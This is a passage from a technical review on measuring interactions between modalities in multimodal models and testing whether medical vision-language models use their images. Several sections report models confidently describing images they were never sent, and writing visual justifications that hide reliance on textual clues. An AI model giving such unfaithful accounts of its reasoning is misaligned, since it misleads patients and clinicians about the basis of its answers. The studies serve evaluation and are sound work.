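In every design, the slides accounted for roughly 40% of the output, the genes for 50 to 60%, and interactions for 3 to 5%. Swift and colleagues avoided the problem with probabilities by measuring contributions to the logarithm of the risk, where an additive model has exactly zero interaction. They confirmed this with a simple late-fusion model. They also added up the sizes of the effects patient by patient, so that opposite effects didn't cancel.

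Their formula for the interaction share combines the full Shapley values with a separate interaction term, although the Shapley values already include the interaction. In their worked example, the log-risk is 0 with neither source, 0.4 with the slide, 0.6 with the genes and 1.05 with both. The Shapley values should be 0.425 for the slide and 0.625 for the genes, which add up to 1.05. The paper prints 0.6 for the genes, so its total appears correct only because it adds a separate interaction of 0.025. Wenderoth and colleagues' definition gives main effects of 0.4 and 0.6 and an interaction of 0.05, so the interaction share is 4.8%, not the 2.4% in the paper.

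On a pure XOR task, the printed formula would give 33%, because the two Shapley values and the interaction term are all the same size. But Swift and colleagues report 99.7% for their XOR test, so their code probably follows the original definition. If it follows the printed formula instead, the interaction shares in the table should be about twice as large, or 6 to 10%, and these models would still be close to additive.

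The paper's evidence only weakly supports its headline claim of an "inverse relationship", in which better models rely less on interactions. The rank correlation is −0.80, but with only four designs, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance a third of the time. The three better designs also differ by only 0.012 in C-index, so the pattern depends mostly on the one poor design.

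That model may have been badly trained. It was meant to replicate, on a larger set of patients, an earlier model with a combined score of 0.831 (an average of the C-index and a measure of calibration). Swift and colleagues raised its C-index from 0.636 to 0.71 by searching more thoroughly for settings. They also report that ten-fold cross-validation of this design gave an average interaction share of 1.05%. If that figure were in the table, the worst model would have the least interaction instead of the most.

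Interaction shares also varied widely between patients. Median survival was 34 months in the half of patients with higher shares and 114 months in the other half. Swift and colleagues warn against interpreting this difference as biological, because the share is calculated from the model's risk predictions, which are related to survival by design.

The more solid result is that four different fusion networks all behaved almost additively. For a typical patient, a doctor who saw only the separate contributions of the slide and the genes would miss little of what the network computed. The slide's contribution would still need explaining, as it would in a single-source model.

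### How masking and sample size change the score

An interaction score depends on what replaces a missing modality. Swift and colleagues normally replaced it with the average over all patients, which gave the cross-attention model its score of 3.03%. Replacing it with another patient's data gave 3.51%, but replacing it with zeros gave 12.13%.

A score that multiplies one number from each source shows how this can happen. Suppose both numbers average 10 and a patient has 11 on each:

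| Stand-in for a missing source | Neither source | One source | Both sources | Main effects | Interaction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (10) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 10 and 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 121 | 0 and 0 | 121 | 100% |

Both calculations are correct for the same formula, but using zero means comparing the patient with someone who could not exist. Using the average shows that the product behaves almost like a sum among patients whose numbers stay near 10. This may also be why the bilinear network, which multiplies its sources by design, had an interaction share of only 3.72%.

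For an additive model, the measured interaction is zero whatever replaces the missing source. The jump to 12.13% therefore shows that the cross-attention network does use interactions, but mostly for inputs unlike any patient's. Similarly, Madaan and colleagues prefer shuffling to blank inputs because blanks can make a model behave unpredictably. But shuffling can also create unrealistic pairs. Although each input is real, a pair might combine the slide of a slow-growing tumour with the genes of an aggressive one.

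Small test sets add random error. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, used InterSHAP to check whether their training method increased interaction. They trained each version 15 times from different random starts. The average score rose from 5.8% to 7.3% on 1,058 test examples of humour, and from 1.3% to 2.5% on 3,262 intensive-care cases. On the humour data, scores for the same method typically varied by about two points between runs, more than the 1.5-point increase in the average.

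Wen and colleagues had only 686 examples of sentiment and 138 of sarcasm, so they judged the score too noisy to compare methods. The glioma scores come from 115 test patients and five training runs. Swift and colleagues report that the average score was fairly stable between runs, but that doesn't show how much it would change with different patients. The finding that all four scores are low is more reliable than any ranking of them.

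### Why a low score describes the model and not the task

InterSHAP doesn't use the correct answers. It measures how a trained model responds to its inputs, not how it ought to respond. If a task depends entirely on an interaction between inputs, such as XOR, a network that failed to learn that interaction could get a low score.

Models trained on the same data can also get different scores. Wenderoth and colleagues measured 1.2% for a basic network and 6.8% for a more elaborate one on the same task, predicting diagnosis codes in intensive care. Wen and colleagues kept the data the same and changed only the training method.

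Chen and colleagues report larger changes for MSCR, their method of encouraging a model to combine its modalities. With the same data and network design, MSCR raised the InterSHAP score from 5.2% to 10.3% for emotions, from 4.7% to 9.2% for events and from 12.1% to 18.2% for actions. But these increases may not all come from the model combining its modalities. The standard network in the study joins its two representations with a single linear layer. If nothing nonlinear follows, each class score is a sum of separate contributions from the two modalities, and any interaction that InterSHAP finds must come from converting those scores to probabilities. A training method that made the model more confident could then raise the InterSHAP score even if the model had not learned to combine its modalities.

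The glioma study leaves a similar question open because its slide and gene encoders were trained separately, and nothing in that training favoured keeping details that matter only in combination with the other source. Swift and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed interactions before the fusion networks could use them, and that training the encoders and fusion networks together might reveal more. Their result is evidence that these fusion networks mostly add up their sources, but it doesn't rule out that a tumour's genes sometimes change what its appearance means.

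Hessel and Lee say EMAP has the same limit, in that researchers can learn no more from it about the reasoning a real task requires than they can from comparing models. To learn about the task itself, they suggest estimating how well people would do if their judgements were additive. For example, researchers could ask some people to rate only the texts and others only the photographs, add the two ratings, and compare the result with the judgements of people who saw both.

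## Tests that remove or swap the image

EMAP leaves a model's accuracy unchanged both when the model adds up evidence from text and image and when it uses only the text. To tell these cases apart, researchers keep the question fixed, change the image and check whether the answer changes.

### Three ways to change the image

Removing the image shows how many questions a model can answer from the text alone, but not what the model does when the image is there. The result also depends on how the model handles a missing image, since a model that declines to answer scores zero even if it could have guessed well.

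Replacing the image with noise, a black rectangle or an unrelated photograph keeps the format of the input but removes the original image's information. However, the replacement can make a model behave unpredictably, as Madaan and colleagues warned about blank inputs.

Swapping in the image from another case gives the model a realistic input with the wrong content. A model that relies on the image should change its answer if the new image supports a different one. If both images support the same answer, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model used the image. A changed answer shows only that something in the image mattered, so *ModaLens* (2026), which nearly always swaps a chest X-ray for another of the same patient, claims to measure sensitivity to the image, not whether the model found the disease in question.

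*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) applied all three changes to yes-or-no medical questions and averaged the results over 21 combinations of model and dataset:

| Input | Accuracy | Same answer as with the real image | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Question only | 54.4% | 60.4% | 79.0% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 57.3% | 79.4% |
| Random image | 56.0% | 61.9% | 90.1% |

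Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers, with the average shares of "yes" found here, would agree about half the time. The models' answers stayed the same only 7 to 11 percentage points more often than that, although the paper stresses how many did not change. The models' confidence is more worrying, because it was slightly higher with a random image than with the right one.

The problem is older than current models. In the 2010s, a system could often answer "tennis" to questions beginning "What sport is" without using the picture. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues describe in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) how researchers responded with balanced datasets. These include VQA 2.0, which Hessel and Lee used to test EMAP, and VQA-CP, which changes the common answers between training and testing.

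### Answers about images that nobody sent

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories. They asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 these questions without showing them the images. On average, the models described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

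Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing the images, 200 times for each kind. The model diagnosed disease far more often than it reported normal results, and the common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

The same researchers ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, had only yes-or-no questions in the version they used, so a model with 75% accuracy could keep two-thirds of it by guessing at random. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images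 and about 44% without, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20 points expected from random guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%.

Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Counts elsewhere in their paper contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 32% of the MicroVQA questions correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. Perhaps the counts come from a separate run.

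Models did worse when they were told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when it was removed without warning. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues tried this. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects, better with it in five and equally well in two. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also uses subtler patterns in the questions. They concede that they inferred this mechanism from the model's behaviour. An instruction to guess might also just make the model reason less carefully.

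Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who ask models to guess will underestimate how many questions the models can answer without images. Pokrywka and colleagues therefore removed the images from their own tests without telling the models.

In their written reasoning, the models described visual features that would justify the chosen answer and seldom mentioned the clue in the wording. Asadi and colleagues noticed no difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote when given a real image.

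### Questions that give away their answers

A small model without image input can beat much larger ones if the questions follow a pattern. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on about 573,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

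The comparison with radiologists is uneven, since they presumably had not studied half a million questions from the same source. The result shows that many answers in ReXVQA can be inferred from the wording alone. A different model learned this pattern, so the result doesn't show that the frontier models ignored the X-rays.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, looked for such patterns in 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. They averaged accuracy over 13 configurations of openly available models:

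| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Some clues were in the wording of the answer options. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues evened out the wording without changing the medical content, accuracy fell by 6.58 points. In another 101 questions, wrong options stood out because of words such as "always" and "never", and rewriting those options lowered accuracy by 3.50 points.

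How much a benchmark appears to require its images also depends on the model tested. *PathoJev* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on eight sets of pathology and other medical questions. Removing the images lowered its score by 6.7 to 35.5 points on seven of them. On PathVQA, its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 62.1%, while a 27-billion-parameter version fell only from 95.1% to 86.2%.

Expert screening doesn't remove every clue. For *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed require the image. Many ask only for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66.28% with the images and 37.71% without them, while guessing would give 20%. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored about 37% without images. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

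Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The clue must therefore have been in the original set of options. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the options together can reveal it. The model may also have been trained on these published questions.

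### Why a filtered benchmark can score below chance

Wang and colleagues used their findings to build a harder set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM. Without the image, accuracy was 5.21%, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, so something must have led the models to wrong answers.

The likely reason is how the researchers selected the questions. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 1,000 five-option questions and gets 200 right. If a researcher removes those 200 and the model repeats its guesses on the other 800, it scores 0%, although the model has not changed. Wang and colleagues selected questions partly by difficulty and by how much they depended on the image. That would favour questions whose text suggests a plausible but wrong answer, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

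Asadi and colleagues clean benchmarks by removing every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without its image. This eliminated about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, again below chance, even with the images. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

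With the full input, accuracy on the 1,000 MedQA-MM questions was 26.59%, about 21 points above the text-only score. That gap is a poor measure of how much the models used the images, because the way the questions were selected lowered the text-only score. Accuracy rose slightly, to 28.47%, when the models were given only the image and the answer options. In a sample of 300 errors, an AI judge attributed 32 to misleading question text.

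### Swapping chest X-rays between patients

Swaps avoid many of these difficulties. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five were multimodal, two received only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, received only the image, with a separate simple classifier for each finding.

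For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In a same-label swap, the new patient's record agreed with the old one on that finding. In an opposite-label swap, one patient had the finding and the other didn't. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that each system kept:

| System | Kept after same-label swap | Kept after opposite-label swap | Category |
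|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 46.4% | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 51.6% | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 46.5% | uses image |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 40.5% | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 85.0% | unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 100% | ignores image |
| Two text-only models | 100% | 100% | ignores image |

An ideal system would keep all its answers when the disease status stays the same (first column) and change all of them when the status changes (second column). LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral-Small-4-119B sometimes changed its answer, but about equally often in both columns, so its changes were unrelated to disease status. The other four systems changed their answers much more often when the disease status changed. The systems fell into the same groups on a second collection of X-rays.

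Four systems kept about half their correct answers even though the new X-ray made those answers wrong. RAD-DINO kept 40.5% without ever receiving the question. It must have misread the new X-ray in most of those cases, although its separate classifiers may also have learned how common each finding is. The three multimodal systems in this group kept only 6 to 11 percentage points more, so much of their failure to change answers could come from misreading the X-rays rather than from answering based on the question alone.

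Removing or replacing the X-ray gave less consistent results. When shown noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that use the image output "no" for every yes/no question they answered. Their accuracy on those questions therefore equalled the share whose correct answer was "no", which depends on the dataset and not on how the models use an X-ray. Qwen3-VL kept 64% of its correct answers with no image, but at most 41% with noise or the cat. Gemma often declined to answer on the grounds that the picture showed no chest.

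One of the text-only models scored 55.3% over all the questions, higher than two of the multimodal systems did. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes". For the questions that needed the X-ray, Lotfinia and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, so that a constant answer scores 50%. The text-only model scored 53.0% and Gemma 63.4%. Gemma did use the image, but it still wasn't good at reading X-rays.

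Two radiologists read 200 of the cases, half of them with the finding. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Such comparisons can be misleading when every patient has the finding, as in a second set of 80 cases. LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers "yes", scored 100% on that set, while three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region that radiologists had marked as showing the disease. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used the image, while covering an equal area elsewhere changed 10% to 15%. Covering the marked region in the reader-study cases changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. Signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box, so even a reader who uses the image carefully can keep the same answer. The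 systems' low rates therefore don't necessarily mean that they rarely use the right part of the X-ray.

### Current frontier models

Most of these tests used models from 2025 or smaller open ones. Pokrywka and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 286 questions with images from Polish specialist medical exams. The questions are not public before the exam. They judged that all but 15 needed the image. On the questions with candidates' answers available, GPT-5.6 scored 77.8% and the candidates scored 70.1%. Across the nine models in the study, the question text provided more useful information than the image, and accuracy was lower on questions that depended mainly on the image.

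*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gurram used an image-editing tool to paint over a lesion, such as a polyp, with what looked like normal tissue. In a control version, the tool painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion visible. This is a finer test than swapping whole images, which changes everything in the picture.

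The models recognised most real lesions, but they also reported between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased ones. Some of those reports may have been right, because the editing evidently left signs of disease behind or created new ones. Two trainee physicians who didn't know which images Gurram had edited still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of images with erased lesions.

Colonoscopy images give clearer evidence, because most of the signs that remained after erasure were in other kinds of image. The frontier models still reported 45% of the polyps erased from colonoscopy images. In training data, a question such as "Is there a polyp?" usually comes with a picture of a polyp, so the wording alone may make a model more likely to answer "yes".

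Gurram trained a 4-billion-parameter model on edited images, and it reported only 1% of the polyps that had been erased from the images, so the error is avoidable. But the training was aimed at this kind of test, and the model missed all 48 cases of collapsed lung in images from another source. Gurram traced this partly to an early stage of training that included only four images showing the condition. A retrained version found 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

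The frontier models responded to the lesions. They were 27 to 47 percentage points more likely to deny a finding, or refer the case to a doctor, when Gurram erased the lesion than when the edit was elsewhere in the image. A model that ignored the image would respond the same way to both edits.

### Evidence that models do use images

A model that scores highly without images may still use them when it has them. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The picture shows the colour, but the question and options already favour grey. In PID terms, the information is redundant, so accuracy can't show whether the model used the picture, the wording or both. Asadi and colleagues likewise write that they do not claim models never use images.

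Some of Gu and colleagues' results are better evidence that models use the image than that they ignore it. When they replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones, GPT-5 scored 20% without the image and 90.9% with it, with nothing else changed between the two tests.

In another test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they attribute to brittle associations between images and answers. But GPT-5 still chose the new correct answer about half the time, even though the text was unchanged. A model that relied only on the text would have repeated its old answers, nearly all of which were now wrong.

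### Why reliance on one modality matters for explanation

Answering questions about images properly requires an interaction. Suppose one X-ray shows pneumonia and another shows a broken rib, and a model has to answer two questions about each:

| | X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray with broken rib |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there pneumonia?" | yes | no |
| "Is there a broken rib?" | no | yes |

This is the same pattern as sarcasm about the weather, so no additive model gets all four answers right. The question determines which part of the image matters. A model that answers from the question alone has no interaction between question and image to explain. For example, LLaVA-Med-7B always answered "yes" in the X-ray audit, which fully explains its answers there.

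The danger is that a model gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation. For example, a heat map or written reason may point to a shadow on the lung when the model would give the same answer for any X-ray. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how often this might happen in three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model described something visual but gave the same answer when they replaced the image with a random one from the same benchmark. These figures are upper limits, because the same answer was sometimes correct for the random image too.

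Training for accuracy can make a model even less sensitive to the image. One version was trained on medical images and questions, with a reward for each correct answer. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the original model, but it changed its answer after only 39.8% of image swaps, down from 48.2%. Over 400 questions, it got about nine more answers right but changed its answer over thirty fewer times.

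You can't tell from a model's confidence which answers depended on the image. In the X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the marked region and separated the correct answers that changed from those that stayed the same. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for the answers that changed and 99.7% for those that didn't. The other systems that used the image were also more confident in the answers that stayed the same.

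## Why interactions are harder to explain than separate contributions

A model that uses both an image and text can be easy to explain if it only adds up their contributions. In an additive model, f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b), where a is the caption and b is the photograph, replacing b with another photograph b′ changes the score by h(b′) − h(b). This change doesn't depend on a, so it is the same for every caption. Two people could therefore explain one input each without seeing the other, and their explanations would add up to the whole score.

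In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) define two variables as interacting if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If a photograph and its caption interact, an explanation of the photograph's contribution to a prediction has to mention the caption.

### One photograph with opposite effects

Suppose a model gives sarcastic posts positive scores and sincere posts negative ones:

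| | Sunny photograph | Grim photograph | Effect of replacing sunny with grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful text | −2 | 2 | +4 |
| Gloomy text | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The grim photograph raises the score by four points when paired with the cheerful text and lowers it by four when paired with the gloomy one. Its average effect is therefore zero, which is correct but gives the false impression that the model ignores photographs.

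Shapley values do better on the picnic post, which pairs cheerful text with a grim photograph. If we fill in a missing input by averaging over the alternatives, the score is 0 with neither input, 0 with either one alone and 2 with both. The text and the photograph therefore get one point each. This equal split is right because neither input has any effect without the other, so there is no reason to favour one.

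As in the earlier Shapley example, an additive model can produce the same credits. Suppose it adds one point for cheerful text and one for a grim photograph, and subtracts one for gloomy text and one for a sunny photograph. Like the interactive model, it gives the picnic post a score of 2. The Liverpool post reverses both inputs, so the additive model gives it −2, while the interactive model still gives it 2.

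*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that Shapley values divide every interaction evenly among the features involved, so they can't show whether a model adds separate effects or combines features in complex ways. A feature can even get zero credit while taking part in several interactions that cancel out. But for additive models, SHAP, the standard method of computing Shapley values for a model's inputs, recovers each term exactly, apart from a constant, if it fills in missing features without regard to the ones still present.

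In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) trained a network on XOR and explained it with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a feature's effects along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. The features got the same credits when both were off as when both were on. In the first case they had no effect, while in the second their two positive effects were cancelled out by a negative interaction.

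### A test for smooth functions

Calculus provides a test for interactions. The derivative of the score with respect to an image feature b measures the effect of a small change in b. Differentiating again, this time with respect to a text feature a, shows whether that effect depends on the text:

∂²f / ∂a∂b

In an additive model, g(a) + h(b), differentiating with respect to b removes g(a) and leaves h′(b). This doesn't contain a, so differentiating it with respect to a gives zero. If this mixed derivative is nonzero anywhere, a and b interact. Friedman and Popescu average its square over the data so that positive and negative values can't cancel. *MultiViz* applies the same test to words and image regions.

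With the earlier coding of +1 for cheerful or sunny and −1 for gloomy or grim, the interactive model is f = −2ab. Its derivative with respect to the photograph is −2a, which is −2 when the text is cheerful and +2 when it is gloomy. A saliency map, which displays first derivatives as a heat map, would show only the value for the post being explained. For a post with cheerful text, an additive model with a slope of −2 would produce the same map. Only the mixed derivative, here −2, shows that the slope depends on the text.

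When the inputs are categories, Friedman and Popescu use differences instead of derivatives. In the table, the photograph's effect beside cheerful text minus its effect beside gloomy text is 4 − (−4) = 8. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) shows that this kind of difference, calculated from four scores, equals the mixed derivative added up over all the inputs in between.

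*MultiViz* calls the derivative test necessary and sufficient, but that is true only for smooth functions. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. These networks are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, as *SmoothHess* (2023) points out. For example, two ReLU units can compute |a − b|, which is XOR for inputs of 0 and 1. The mixed derivative of |a − b| is zero wherever it exists, but the four-score difference is −2. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation before looking for interactions.

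In some models, the inputs make no separate contributions. CLIP, a widely used model, scores how well a caption fits an image. It turns each into a list of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, so every term in the score involves both inputs. Moeller and colleagues note that a first-order method can divide this score among parts of the image or parts of the caption, but can't show which phrase matched which region.

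### Counting pairs and subsets

Suppose a model divides a photograph into 14 rows of 14 patches and reads a caption of 20 words. Describing each feature's separate contribution takes 216 numbers, which fit on one heat map and one highlighted sentence. Pairing each patch with each word gives 196 × 20 = 3,920 cross-modal pairs, so each patch needs 20 numbers instead of one. With 20,000 gene measurements in place of the words, there would be 3.92 million pairs. Interactions can also involve more than two features, and there are 382,200 ways to choose just two patches and a word.

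Moeller and colleagues' method produces a grid of patches and words. The grid has three dimensions, so readers see one slice at a time. They can select a phrase to see a heat map, or select a region to see which words it matched.

Computing exact Shapley values for an arbitrary model requires a score for every subset of features, and 216 features have 2²¹⁶ subsets, a number with 66 digits. Even estimates can be slow. Janizek and colleagues calculated that estimating all pairwise Shapley interactions in 1,000 examples would take about 1,000 hours for a small network with 500 input features. Their method, which uses derivatives, was much faster at that size.

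These numbers are large more because of the level of detail than because there are two modalities. The photograph alone has 2¹⁹⁶ subsets, which is already too many to evaluate, and the words multiply that by about a million. If we treat each modality as a single feature, there are four subsets, and we can calculate the interaction exactly. We then learn how strongly the photograph and the caption interact, but not which parts of them do.

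One compromise is to treat features that interact as a group, though finding the right groups is hard. For the picnic post, assigning two points to cheerful words and a flood together explains the score completely. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that m groups are enough to represent any polynomial with m terms without error, whereas models with one contribution per feature can't represent even some simple sums of products. It also shows that their minimum total error grows exponentially with the number of features. This total covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so the average error per subset need not grow.

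### Pairs the model never met

Shapley values and four-score differences both require scores for inputs other than the one being explained. In the brain-cancer study, the choice of stand-in for a missing source changed one network's measured interaction from 3% to 12%. The training data may not determine these scores. If cheerful text always came with sunny photographs during training, and gloomy text with grim ones, the data would determine only two of the four scores in the table. The interaction depends on all four, so it would depend partly on how the network generalised to the mismatched pairs.

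When two inputs are strongly correlated, a model can represent an additive relationship just as accurately with an interaction as without one. Friedman and Popescu call such an interaction spurious. To check for it, they generate artificial outcomes from an additive model, retrain on those outcomes and measure how much interaction still appears.

People write captions to fit their photographs, so this problem is probably common in multimodal data. Masking part of a photograph can also give an image classifier an unnatural input, but here each input may be ordinary by itself and only the combination unnatural, as with the shuffled slides and genes. Neutral stand-ins don't solve the problem. Moeller and colleagues use a black image and a row of blank tokens. The pairwise contributions they calculate add up to CLIP's score only if the model gives a score of roughly zero to any pair that includes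 either stand-in.

### No common unit

*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (Liang, 2024) treats heterogeneity and interaction as separate principles of multimodal data. A word, unlike a pixel, usually means something by itself, and the activity of a gene means something mainly to a specialist. Even within one modality, the choice of unit can be arbitrary. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats each pixel as a feature but acknowledges that what counts as a feature of an image is ambiguous.

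When modalities interact, the credit each one gets can depend on how we divide the input into units. Suppose a model gives one point if the text is cheerful and water covers the whole photograph, and zero otherwise. If the units are the text and the photograph, each gets half a point. If we cut the photograph into two halves, both of which must show water, the text and the two halves each get a third of a point. The photograph's total rises to two-thirds, although the model hasn't changed. With four quarters, it would be four-fifths. In an additive model, the photograph's total stays the same however we divide it.

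### Limits on attributions for any model

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that common attribution methods can fail even at simple tasks. Their theorem covers methods that meet two conditions. The credits assigned to the features must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, and in a model without interactions, each feature must get the credit it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

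A user sees the credit for one feature and has to choose between two possibilities, such as whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. For a rich enough class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances, over all models in the class, of choosing correctly under each possibility. Choosing by coin toss makes their sum exactly 1.

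The credit given to a drug's dose compares the patient with a distant baseline, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change in dose, which is what the user wants to know. Suppose the benefit is 0 without the drug, rises to 7 at a dose of 8 and falls to 5 at a dose of 10. Compared with no drug, the dose of 10 gets a credit of +5. That might suggest that a higher dose would help more, but the benefit is already falling. Another drug whose benefit rises steadily to 5 would get the same credit.

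Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on local changes did better on some tables but were also close to guessing on images.

None of this shows that multimodal models are especially hard to explain. The dose example has only one feature, so it can't contain an interaction, and none of the eight datasets combined images with text. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient answers the question correctly for small enough changes. Running the model many times works too. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would usually be enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten pixels, assuming its output can't change too abruptly.

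Bilodeau and colleagues' result is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's finding that SHAP recovers additive models exactly, because SHAP recovers the value of a term at one point, not its slope there. For an additive model, we can compute the credit at many doses and plot the curve, which shows where the benefit starts to fall. With interactions, the same dose gets different credits in different patients, so the points scatter around the curve. This makes the plot a weaker remedy for the problem Bilodeau and colleagues describe.

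In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if the functions the model could still be are less complex as a class than those the prediction alone allowed. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if the functions have small slopes and little curvature. The mixed derivative is one part of curvature, so weak interactions help, but each feature's own curve must also be fairly straight.

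Günther and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 called for an end to such after-the-fact explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Rudin proposes building models that people can understand directly. For tasks like the brain-cancer one, where interactions made up only a few per cent of the output, a model that adds up one term per source might lose little accuracy. Detecting sarcasm in both directions requires an interaction, but a simple interaction can be easy to understand. The formula −2ab explains the interactive model completely if a and b are understandable measures of mood. But a deep network usually learns its own unlabelled versions of a and b.

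Additive models aren't always easy to explain either. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that Shapley values are quick to compute for a sum of smooth curves, but become #P-hard once a cut-off turns the sum into a yes-or-no decision. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The cut-off also creates interactions. In the points system for one-way sarcasm, a grim photograph always adds one point, but it changes the verdict only beside cheerful text. It's therefore better to explain the score and state the cut-off separately, although even the score's Shapley values are #P-hard to compute if the terms are neural networks with continuous inputs.

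### Objections to the claim

Rüffer, Mateja and Heinzl (2026), in *Explaining Multimodal AI Predictions*, write that reasoning across modalities makes a model more opaque and creates challenges beyond those of unimodal AI. But models with one modality contain interactions too. Janizek and colleagues tested two text models on "this movie was not bad". One correctly classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction for "not bad" was positive although "bad" is a negative word. The other, which mostly picked up negative interactions such as "movie bad", classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes the same computational problem in language models, where measuring exactly what Shapley values miss takes too much computation to be practical.

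The earlier count supports this objection. The 216 patches and words form 23,220 pairs, and 19,300 of those lie within the photograph or within the caption. Cross-modal interactions are therefore not a new kind of obstacle, though they add the problems of mismatched units and pairs absent from the model's training data. Even so, a multimodal model isn't necessarily harder to explain than a single-source one, because a second source can replace interactions within the first. A model might need a complicated combination of pixels to judge a tumour's grade from a slide, but only a few words to find it in a pathology report. Rüffer and colleagues' paper is a conceptual review, so it can't establish how often a second source makes a model harder or easier to explain.

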